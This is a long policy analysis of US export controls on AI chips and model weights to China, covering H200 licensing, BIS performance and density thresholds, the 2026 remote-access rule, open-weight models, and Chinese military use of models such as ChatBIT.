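At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. His objection is about capabilities. A model that plans missile strikes works equally well whoever made the chip it runs on, and buying from Nvidia would not make China's armed forces harmless.

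BIS itself argued in 2022 that military-civil fusion makes it hard to keep chips from military users, which weakens any defence of the sales that relies on the January rule to do so. The licences that BIS granted in the months after the rule weaken that defence further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures for four Chinese buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) points out that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it alleges have military backing. Being on the list doesn't prove that a company would pass its chips to the army, but these approvals are hard to reconcile with the "north star" that Estevez described in 2022.

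Those who want to limit training capacity object instead to the timing. A chip adds to China's computing power as soon as it is installed and for years afterwards, while any leverage from selling it comes later, if at all. A cut-off in 2028 would stop new deliveries and perhaps software support, but the chips delivered in 2026 would still be running in Chinese data centres.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds trace the whole dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. One camp, which they identify with Anthropic and many China hawks, expects that models may soon be able to build their successors without human help, and that whoever develops such models first could gain a decisive lead. In their view, the United States has a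 short period in which its advantage in computing power matters most, and selling chips then would be a serious mistake.

Some in this camp also want to slow American AI development for safety reasons. They think doing so would be too risky unless China slowed down too, which gives them another reason to support strict controls.

According to Rhodium, Nvidia's Jensen Huang leads the other camp, which regards self-improvement as another ordinary step in AI development. If they are right, there is time for dependence to build up, and tighter controls would mainly speed up the growth of China's own chip industry.

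Goujon and Reynolds write that the full version is "not yet possible but may be nearing". If it is, the timing favours the first camp, because dependence takes years to become useful. A policy that supplies computing power in the meantime relies on nothing major happening in those years.

### Beijing's reluctance to buy

The dependence argument also assumes that China will accept the offer, which Beijing has been reluctant to do. In December 2025, within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks himself said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips. The report on the House panel's letter mentions Chinese incentives of up to 70 billion dollars for the domestic industry. By late February 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, a Commerce official told the House, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

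When deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent did begin, Beijing controlled them with its own import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

Lutnick's position faces a serious problem if Beijing admits just enough Nvidia chips to cover what Huawei can't supply. The sales would then add to China's training capacity but take few orders from Huawei, which was their intended benefit to the United States.

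However, companies applied for permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China in the six months to May 2026, according to the House committee's figures. Applications are easy to file and may overstate demand, but a total this large suggests that Chinese developers still want American chips, against their government's wishes. Beijing's restrictions suggest that it takes the danger of dependence seriously. They also make it unlikely that the United States can create that dependence simply by offering to sell.

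The controls can't have started Beijing's drive for self-reliance, though they probably made it more urgent. China adopted its *Made in China 2025* industrial plan in 2015, seven years before the first chip rules.

### Kessler's "trivial" exports

On 14 July 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". He also spoke of a "very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then, Commerce had approved around ten Chinese firms as buyers.

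Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, defended the policy of selling chips by telling Congress that hardly any had been sold. He meant to reassure critics who feared that the sales would strengthen China, and he may simply have been answering them on their own terms. By the standard of Lutnick's argument, however, he was admitting that the policy had failed, because buyers can't become addicted to chips they don't receive.

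Members of both parties pressed him on other points. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in wider negotiations with China. Meeks noted that Commerce had not added a Chinese company to one of its control lists since October, the longest gap in more than ten years. Reuters had reported a month earlier that Commerce was holding off on listing more than 100 companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked why Commerce's guidance appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

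The number of approvals became public only in November, when the committee released licensing data. Commerce approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, about a quarter of the number requested. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The approvals do not contradict Kessler's testimony, which concerned shipments. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). But 879,000 chips would be far from trivial if they arrived.

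Some chips did arrive after the hearing. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in its latest quarter. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved by May. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

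The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, also reported that month that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, he sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies. If the sources are right, Kessler wanted the sales to go ahead while he was telling Congress how few there had been, but this does not reveal his reason. He could have believed the dependence argument, wanted to protect the trade truce, or just been carrying out the president's decision.

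### The November 2026 rule

A scandal at Nvidia shifted the balance inside the administration. In early November, leaks revealed that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of the Singapore company Megaspeed. US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The company also rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Jensen Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board, according to Rhodium Group. Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed.

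On 15 November BIS announced its rule on remote access, which requires licences for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies above a set volume. BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes its own rules, and agencies rarely say publicly that someone else wrote one. Rhodium called the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup".

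Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to the Huang scandal, but the idea was older. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported in August that a small group inside the administration was working on such a rule, and the House had already passed a bill with the same purpose. The scandal probably explains why the rule came out that week, and perhaps why the Treasury wrote it, but not why officials wanted one.

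BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around "existing restrictions on access to sensitive American technology" by renting computers in third countries. This explains why restrictions on purchased chips should also cover rented ones, but not what the restrictions are for. In the same release, BIS said the United States was committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology", which is Lutnick's theme, while preventing uses that threaten national security.

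However, the rule fits badly with the dependence argument. An administration that mainly wanted dependence would have encouraged renting and been more cautious about sales. A Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia depends heavily on its supplier, because it owns no hardware, pays every month, and can quickly lose access. A company that buys H200s and installs them in China keeps them even if Washington later changes its policy.

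If the controls are meant to deny the capacity to train new models, the rule is easy to understand, because a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. The rule also helps deny existing capabilities, since the same rented chips can run models for a military contractor.

Moolenaar welcomed the rule for the Select Committee the day after the announcement. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it an important step in "keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" that would also help "protect America's lead in the AI race". He thus combined the aims of controlling who uses the chips and staying ahead, much as Biden's officials had. He also said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Taken literally, that is compatible with selling the H200, a decision for which he had demanded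 evidence eleven months earlier.

### Commerce, the Treasury and the president

The timing doesn't quite support the conclusion that the administration tried to create dependence and then returned to limiting capacity. In the same month, BIS extended until 10 January 2027 the suspension of a rule that would have applied its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its lists. The background section of its notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), gives no reason for the extension. The January policy on the H200 was also still in force on 2 December, when Rhodium treated Washington's withdrawal of those licences as a possibility.

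Trump did not choose between his secretaries. On 16 November, as he left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The two sides were enforcement and good relations with Beijing, neither of which is a view about what chip controls should deny.

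Since 2025, the administration has consistently refused to license Blackwell chips for China. All three aims support that refusal, so we can't tell from it which of them the administration holds. The aims conflict over the H200, which can train strong models but is old enough to be considered for sale. Policy on that chip has changed with the trade talks and with who had influence over the president. On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying them without a licence. Rhodium expects policy to continue on a "muddled path" between selling and restricting, partly because the White House fears Chinese retaliation.

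## What do the rules' own thresholds and exemptions show about their target?

Officials have given several reasons for the chip controls and have seldom ranked them. The rules are more specific, because BIS had to decide which chips need a licence, how many chips to allow, and which models to exempt. If the aim is to limit training capacity, these limits should follow what training requires, whereas if it is to deny existing capabilities, BIS would probably also restrict trained models and worry about the fairly small number of chips needed to run one.

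### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, and chipmakers count each such step as two operations. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers).

Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 495 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same.

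The formula dates from the October 2023 revision. In the original rule, BIS multiplied bit length by "TOPS" (trillions of operations per second). A commenter complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation, and BIS agreed and wrote a stricter definition. The main limit stayed at 4,800, which Nvidia's older A100 exceeds by about 4 per cent.

TPP leaves out memory speed, which matters more for running a model than for training it. To produce one token for one user, a chip must read every weight it needs from memory, and it does only about two operations with each. In training, it processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic is more often the bottleneck. A limit on TPP alone therefore restricts training models more tightly than running them.

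The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory bandwidth is higher, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. Chinese companies could buy it freely until April 2025. If BIS had mainly wanted to stop them from running strong models, leaving memory bandwidth out of the test would have been a serious mistake.

Leaving memory out of the thresholds may have been a mistake, since BIS has gradually added it. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of the fast memory used in AI chips, calling it critical to "AI training and inference at scale". Under the January 2026 rule that opened the way for the H200, BIS reviews a chip case by case if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The thresholds were first based on a chip's usefulness for training models and now also cover its usefulness for running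 them.

### Why BIS replaced the link test with a density test

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did the same AI arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but had slower links, so they were legal to sell to China. Engineers can arrange a training run so that the chips exchange less data, and a year later BIS had concluded that some chips outside its limits were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones.

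In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore dropped the test for links, so a fast enough chip now needed a licence however slow its links to other chips were. The bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the revised definition of a restricted chip does not contain it.

BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Only parts made with advanced transistors count towards the area. The law firm Baker McKenzie says both changes were meant to counter workarounds. In particular, BIS wanted to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal the restricted ones.

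The A100 shows how the density limit works. It has a TPP of about 4,990 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6. If a manufacturer split the design into three smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,660, far below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could use three of them in place of each A100. But each chip would still have a density of about 6, just above the limit of 5.92 at which the 2023 rule puts data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 in the most restricted class.

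A manufacturer can still stay under the density limit by making a chip that is slow for its size. The H20, for example, uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but performs only a fraction of the arithmetic. The limit doesn't stop a Chinese company from assembling a lot of computing power out of weak chips, but it makes each unit of that power more expensive.

The density limit is good evidence that BIS was concerned about total computing power, because a government worried only about what one excellent chip can do would not need it. Total computing power matters most in training, where a developer joins thousands of chips for a single task. It also matters in running models, since many weak chips can serve many users, so the density limit alone doesn't prove that training was the target. BIS's explanations are stronger evidence. It introduced the new limits under a heading about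 ensuring that chips "for AI training are controlled". It also created a second, less restricted class for weaker chips, because a developer with enough money could still train large AI systems on them.

The exemption for consumer products also suggests that the controls target the capacity to train new models. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt from these controls if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. Someone with a good graphics card can run a small downloaded model at home, but linking thousands of such cards into a training cluster is awkward. BIS also had an obvious commercial reason for the exemption, because video gamers buy these cards.

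### Caps that rise with the frontier

The January 2025 Framework, which BIS never enforced, shows how many chips the bureau considered dangerous. Apart from China and other arms-embargoed countries, BIS divided countries into close allies and the rest, and gave the rest allowances measured in TPP. The table below converts these allowances into H100s.

| Allowance | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
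|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country through ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS called the smallest allowance "low amounts of compute" that posed no significant security risk. It based the allowances for approved companies on the clusters it expected developers to need to train the largest models, and set them about "12 months, or one generation" behind those clusters.

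A cap of this kind keeps these countries behind the United States and its close allies. To deny a country a particular capability, BIS would have estimated the computing power it requires and fixed the cap below that. Instead, BIS let the cap grow eightfold in under three years, which allowed these countries to reach any given level of AI eventually, provided the United States and its close allies had gone further by then.

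China received no allowance. BIS explained that its earlier controls rested on a finding that military and intelligence services in countries of concern could use "even small quantities" of advanced chips. This concern about particular uses better fits the view that the controls are meant to deny existing capabilities, because a few hundred chips cannot train a frontier model but can run one or simulate a missile. Starting at zero is also practical, because small orders add up and BIS can't easily inspect Chinese data centres to see whether a thousand small buyers have pooled their chips.

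### The control on weights

BIS did try once to restrict trained models directly. In the same Framework, it created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS would normally have refused licences except for 18 close allies, whose companies could have used an exemption. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips that depend on American technology.

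BIS used the number of operations in a model's training as a proxy for its capability, while accepting that better measures might appear. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because copies of weaker models were already spread worldwide and foreign developers offered such models too, so controlling them "would be ineffective". Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

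BIS's concerns about model weights are the strongest evidence in the rules that the controls target existing capabilities. BIS worried that a terrorist organisation with a copy of the weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. It also noted that a holder of the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. But BIS said the Framework would lower the risk that countries of concern would obtain the most advanced models "or the ability to develop them", which covers both existing capabilities and the capacity to train new models.

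But BIS exempted two groups of models. The first was models whose weights were already published, along with private versions that a company had made by training a published model somewhat further. The second was closed models weaker than the best published one. To apply the second exemption, the government would estimate how many operations it takes to train a model that matches the best published model on common benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations would need no licence.

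The licence threshold would therefore have risen with every major open release. If a developer had published a model as good as closed ones trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for everyone would have risen to that number. A company could also have trained the published model further with up to a quarter as many operations (7.5 × 10²⁵), kept the result private and exported it freely. Even if a Chinese company had published the model, BIS would have stopped controlling American closed models up to that level.

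BIS justified the second exemption partly as relief for developers of closed models. It also reasoned that people who want to misuse AI have "no incentive" to steal a closed model if they can download a better one. BIS thus accepted that the government can no longer deny a capability once it has been published. It limited the controls to capabilities that were still secret, rather than continuing to restrict closed models equivalent to published ones to limit the damage.

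BIS gave different reasons for not restricting publication itself. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It wrote that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. The benefits it listed included independent safety research, defences against cyberattacks, and translation programs from small companies. BIS said the government would keep watching the risks and might act if they grew.

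The Framework also placed no new restriction on using closed models over the internet. This is a large gap if BIS wanted to deny adversaries all use of a model, but a smaller one if it wanted to keep them from getting the weights. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a user, but not once the user has the weights.

### The limit of 12,000,000 TPP

The November 2026 rule removed classification 4E091 and extended the chip controls to rented computing power. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. The new rule only partly abandons that position, because it attaches the licence requirement to the chips. Anyone who ships them to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies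 headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The limit also applies to a group of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

At about 15,800 TPP each, the limit is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

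An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In a real training run, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 per cent of full speed is a reasonable assumption. Together the 760 chips then perform

760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second,

and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 330 million seconds, or ten and a half years. Using 8-bit numbers throughout would cut this to a little over five. A company that wanted to finish in six months with 16-bit numbers would need about 16,000 H100s, 21 times the limit.

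But 760 H100s are enough for many other purposes. They could run eleven copies of Kimi K3, each serving many users at once, at the 64 processors per copy that Moonshot recommends. They could also train an older model such as DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which would take 760 chips about five months.

The limit is hard to interpret because it is much lower than necessary to prevent frontier training, but too high to stop a Chinese company from using a downloaded model. In January 2025, BIS had called more than twice that much computing power a low amount, though it was referring to buyers in friendlier countries.

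One explanation is that BIS wanted a safety margin, because a customer could rent just under the limit from several providers. Renting 760 H100s at each of 21 unconnected data centres would give the customer enough chips for the six-month run. But the chips in a training run must communicate constantly, and connecting the sites for that would probably make them "linked", so they would count as one. Separate copies of a finished model don't need this connection, so the customer could run Kimi K3 at all 21 sites. On this point the rule restricts training more than running models. It can still restrict running them, because commercial services often balance users' requests between sites, which can also make the sites count as linked.

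A low limit also restricts research. Developers use many chips on experiments before a final training run, and many more afterwards to generate training data and have the model practise tasks. A lab limited to 760 chips would fall behind in all of this work, even if it never attempted a run of 10²⁶ operations.

A Chinese company needs a licence to buy a single H100 but can rent up to 760 without one, so the rental limit is fairly generous. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and some minimum was probably necessary so that data centres would not have to apply for a licence for every small Chinese customer. Above the limit, BIS reviews applications case by case and does not presume denial, so the limit marks the point at which the government wants to know more. The limit may also change, since BIS is accepting comments until January 2027 and Morrison Foerster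 suggests that companies comment on it.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or product to show next, saying that they "do not pose the same national security threat". This exemption fits poorly with the capacity reading, because social media companies use large numbers of chips for recommendations and an engineer could switch many of them to training a language model. A rule meant to limit China's total computing power would count those chips. BIS instead looked at how the customer uses them, and it relies on the data centre to notice if that use changes.

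### Other explanations for the design

BIS has put more effort into restricting computing power than into restricting models, and since November 2026 it has had no separate classification for weights. The removal of that classification, 4E091, is only weak evidence about its aims, because BIS removed it along with most of the Framework, which industry and US allies had protested. In June 2026, Commerce had also used export rules to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's closed models, so the government had not given up on denying capabilities that were still secret.

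The simplest alternative explanation is that BIS restricts what it can. The government might care mainly about capabilities but control chips because it has no better tool. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and each chip can be in only one place, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. BIS's remarks about ineffective controls support this explanation.

The difficulty of enforcement explains why BIS didn't control models that were already public or those that Chinese companies publish, but not why it let American companies publish new ones. The government could easily find those companies and stop them before anyone copied a model. BIS chose not to because it thought open models were useful and not yet dangerous enough to restrict. That judgement is consistent with either reading of what the controls are meant to deny.

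Free-speech law is another possible reason. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel held, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that requiring an export licence to publish encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. A second appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. The argument is weaker for weights, which are long lists of numbers that people don't read, but a government lawyer would still have reason to be careful.

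BIS also exempts published material in areas unrelated to AI models. In 2023, when universities worried that new limits on Americans helping Chinese chip factories would affect their research, BIS confirmed that the limits did not cover published information. In 2025 it described its exemption for open models as "consistent with its general practice". Because BIS exempts nearly everything published, its exemption for published weights reveals little about its view of AI.

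Industry pressure probably shaped some of the details. BIS wrote that it exempted the weaker closed models to reduce the cost to their developers, and the exemptions for gaming chips and recommender systems obviously benefit some companies. Pressure explains the overall pattern less well, because BIS restricted chips even though chip companies had a great deal of money at stake.

None of these explanations accounts for the density limit or for allowances set a year behind the frontier. Neither provision has anything to do with published speech, and a fixed allowance would have been easier to administer than one that rose almost every quarter. Both provisions make sense if BIS was trying to control how much computing power others could accumulate compared with the leading developers. They are the best evidence in the rules' design for the view that the controls target the capacity to train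 new models, but only the density limit has ever applied to China.

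## How much of what the controls withhold does a released model supply?

BIS wrote its limits mainly in terms of computing power, but officials mostly justified those limits by what computing power makes possible, such as better weapons, surveillance and cyber attacks. If the controls are meant to withhold those capabilities, a published model seems to defeat them. The argument has four steps:

1. The United States restricts chips because developers use them to make models that can do dangerous things.
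2. A published model is a finished product of such chips.
3. Anyone in China can download it within hours and use everything it can do.
4. Publication therefore gives China what the chip rules withheld.

The argument's first step is true of only part of the official record. Programs that simulate nuclear explosions need the chips themselves, and Sullivan wanted the US to lead in chips regardless of how they were used. The argument is strongest for cyber attacks, intelligence analysis and planning, where a language model can do much of the work.

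The second step is almost entirely true. The third is half true, because a downloaded model has to be run on chips to be of any use. The conclusion is therefore right about whether China has a capability, but it may be wrong about how much of that capability China can use.

### The computation in a download

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the training takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, the computing costs roughly 140 million dollars, while someone who downloads the trained model's weights pays only for a hard drive to store them.

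Running the model takes about two operations per active weight, or 8 × 10¹⁰ for each token. The training computation is therefore equal to

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 1.25 × 10¹⁵ tokens of use,

which is about as much text as ten billion novels. A user who has written less than that with the model has spent less computation on it than its developer did.

The real saving is larger, because whoever downloads the model also avoids the computing power that the developer used on experiments and failed runs. The download also includes abilities that the developer trained the model not to use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

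### ChatBIT

The best-documented military use of an American open-weight model is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers built from Meta's Llama models and described in 2024. Some of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They intended ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for military decision-makers.

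Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported the project for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised. Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because the researchers already had the files.

According to *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), the underlying model has 13 billion weights, and Meta trained it on a trillion tokens. The Chinese researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2, but the release date they give, February 2023, and the trillion tokens both fit the first Llama.

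Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in ordinary training and doubted that it had achieved much. Meta had an interest in playing the project down. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because someone else has already trained the published model on a trillion tokens. Still, fine-tuning on so few records mostly teaches a model the vocabulary and habits of a field and does not turn a weak model into a strong one.

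The reported results leave open how capable ChatBIT is. The researchers compared it with Vicuna-13B, a model of the same size that also derives from Llama, and ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE. These scores measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer, so they don't show whether an officer would make better decisions with the model. In one example from Cheung, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong. Cheung considers ChatBIT a powerful model on this evidence, but a model with extra training on military text would be expected to beat a similar general-purpose model on military questions. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT can do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

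ChatBIT is also a poor example of a release that supplied what the chip rules withheld. At six operations per weight per token, training the original Llama took about

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²² operations,

less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. A hundred H100s could do this in a little over three weeks. Chinese laboratories had far more computing power than that, even with the controls in place, so the download saved the researchers time and money but did not give them something that China was unable to make. What the case does show is that researchers working for the Chinese military will use an American model when it is convenient, whatever its licence says.

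Two Chinese arms manufacturers experimented with Llama 2 at about the same time. Engineers at the aircraft maker AVIC had the model choose general settings for jamming an enemy's radar, while a second program made the rapid adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by 25 to 31 per cent, according to Cheung. Researchers at NORINCO, which makes weapons for ground forces, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Both were research projects and don't show that Llama has reached a fighting unit.

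### Military purchases since ChatBIT

Newer evidence comes from purchasing records that the two House committees examined for their November 2026 report. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises several of the notices. In October 2024 the military wanted to run models from the Chinese developer Zhipu on an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that would support work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. In a notice of 10 July, it asked for DeepSeek at a cyber range, a facility where personnel practise on computer systems, and mentioned "intelligent attack" among the purposes.

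A purchasing notice shows what a buyer wants, and the committees did not identify any real operation that relied on DeepSeek. But these notices are better evidence of serious interest than an academic paper, because the military was prepared to spend money.

An army cares about having a model's weights because it may need to run the model offline. The records show that in May 2026 the military asked for comments on a project that required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to all work on an internal network with no internet connection. A model that its developer offers only online can't meet this requirement, however good it is. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that only possession of the weights lets the Chinese government, banks and armed forces run a model offline and adapt it to classified data.

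Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a closed American model, write summaries of computer code, and trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside the military's own network. This method is called distillation: a smaller model learns from the answers of a stronger one. If GPT-3.5's weights had been public, the unit could have installed it directly.

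So there is a good case for the capability reading on access, because a published model gives restricted users a kind of access that even a paid subscription to a better closed model does not.

### What 2,000 chips can run

What the download leaves out is running capacity. Suppose a country wants to run 100,000 copies of the 40-billion-weight model at once, where a copy means one conversation or task in progress. Each copy produces 50 tokens a second, or over 2,000 words a minute. Together they need

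100,000 × 50 × (8 × 10¹⁰) = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but while it serves users it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If it reaches 20 per cent of full speed, the country needs

4 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (0.2 × 10¹⁵) = 2,000 H100s.

With 200 chips the country could run 10,000 copies, and with none it could not run the model at all. The same 2,000 chips, at 40 per cent utilisation, which is reasonable for training, would need four years to train such a model. Downloading the model therefore saves the country four years of training, but it still has to obtain the 2,000 chips.

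The calculation leaves out several things, and most of them would raise the number of chips:

- The 20 per cent is only a rough allowance for the time that chips spend waiting for memory. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that each of its H800s produced about 1,850 tokens a second with a model of similar size, compared with 2,500 in the example. At DeepSeek's rate the country would need 2,700 chips.
- The model also has to read its instructions, documents and earlier messages. An agent, which works through a long task by itself, may read far more than it writes.
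- The model in the example is unusually cheap to run for the amount of training it received. By the six-operations rule it would have trained on more than 400 trillion tokens. A real developer would probably have built a larger model. With as many active weights as Kimi K3, the 100,000 copies would need about 5,200 chips.

The number is therefore better understood as a few thousand chips than as exactly 2,000.

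### Chinese companies are short of chips to serve users

Chinese developers have learned that having a model's weights isn't enough to meet demand for it. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot had already combined capacity from several cloud providers to develop the model, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*.

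Other Chinese AI companies had the same problem as Moonshot. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) described major developers and cloud companies slowing their services, limiting access and raising prices in April. In November, DeepSeek imposed daily limits on free users and cut off their longest conversations, which use the most computing power (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

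Export controls don't account for all of these shortages. Demand rose very quickly, and American companies ration their services too. Caixin mentions both this surge, especially from coding assistants, and the limited supply of chips. But Chinese companies have fewer ways to respond. In *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), an analyst at Maybank says that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is working at 98 per cent of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

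Although 2,000 chips can run 100,000 copies of a model, whole companies are running out of computing power because they need far more than that. A consumer service with tens of millions of users can easily exhaust its supply, and the same companies also need chips to train their next models. Kok and colleagues cite one estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI computing power, and another that before the November rule those data centres were on course to provide the equivalent of a million H100s by the end of 2026. If both are right, Chinese firms have access to the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s in all, and the 2,000 chips in the example are less than a thousandth of that.

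The Chinese government could therefore get enough chips for an important military project by taking them from other users, which would make waits at a company like DeepSeek slightly longer. But it can't run a frontier model everywhere it would like to. The shortage of chips for running models limits how widely China can use a downloaded model in its economy much more than it limits whether the army can use one at all.

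Computing power also matters when both sides have the same model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. Estimates of this ratio vary, but on that figure the United States could run twenty copies of the model for every Chinese one. If both countries are searching the same software for weaknesses, the one with more copies will usually search more of it in the same time, and publishing the model would not remove that advantage.

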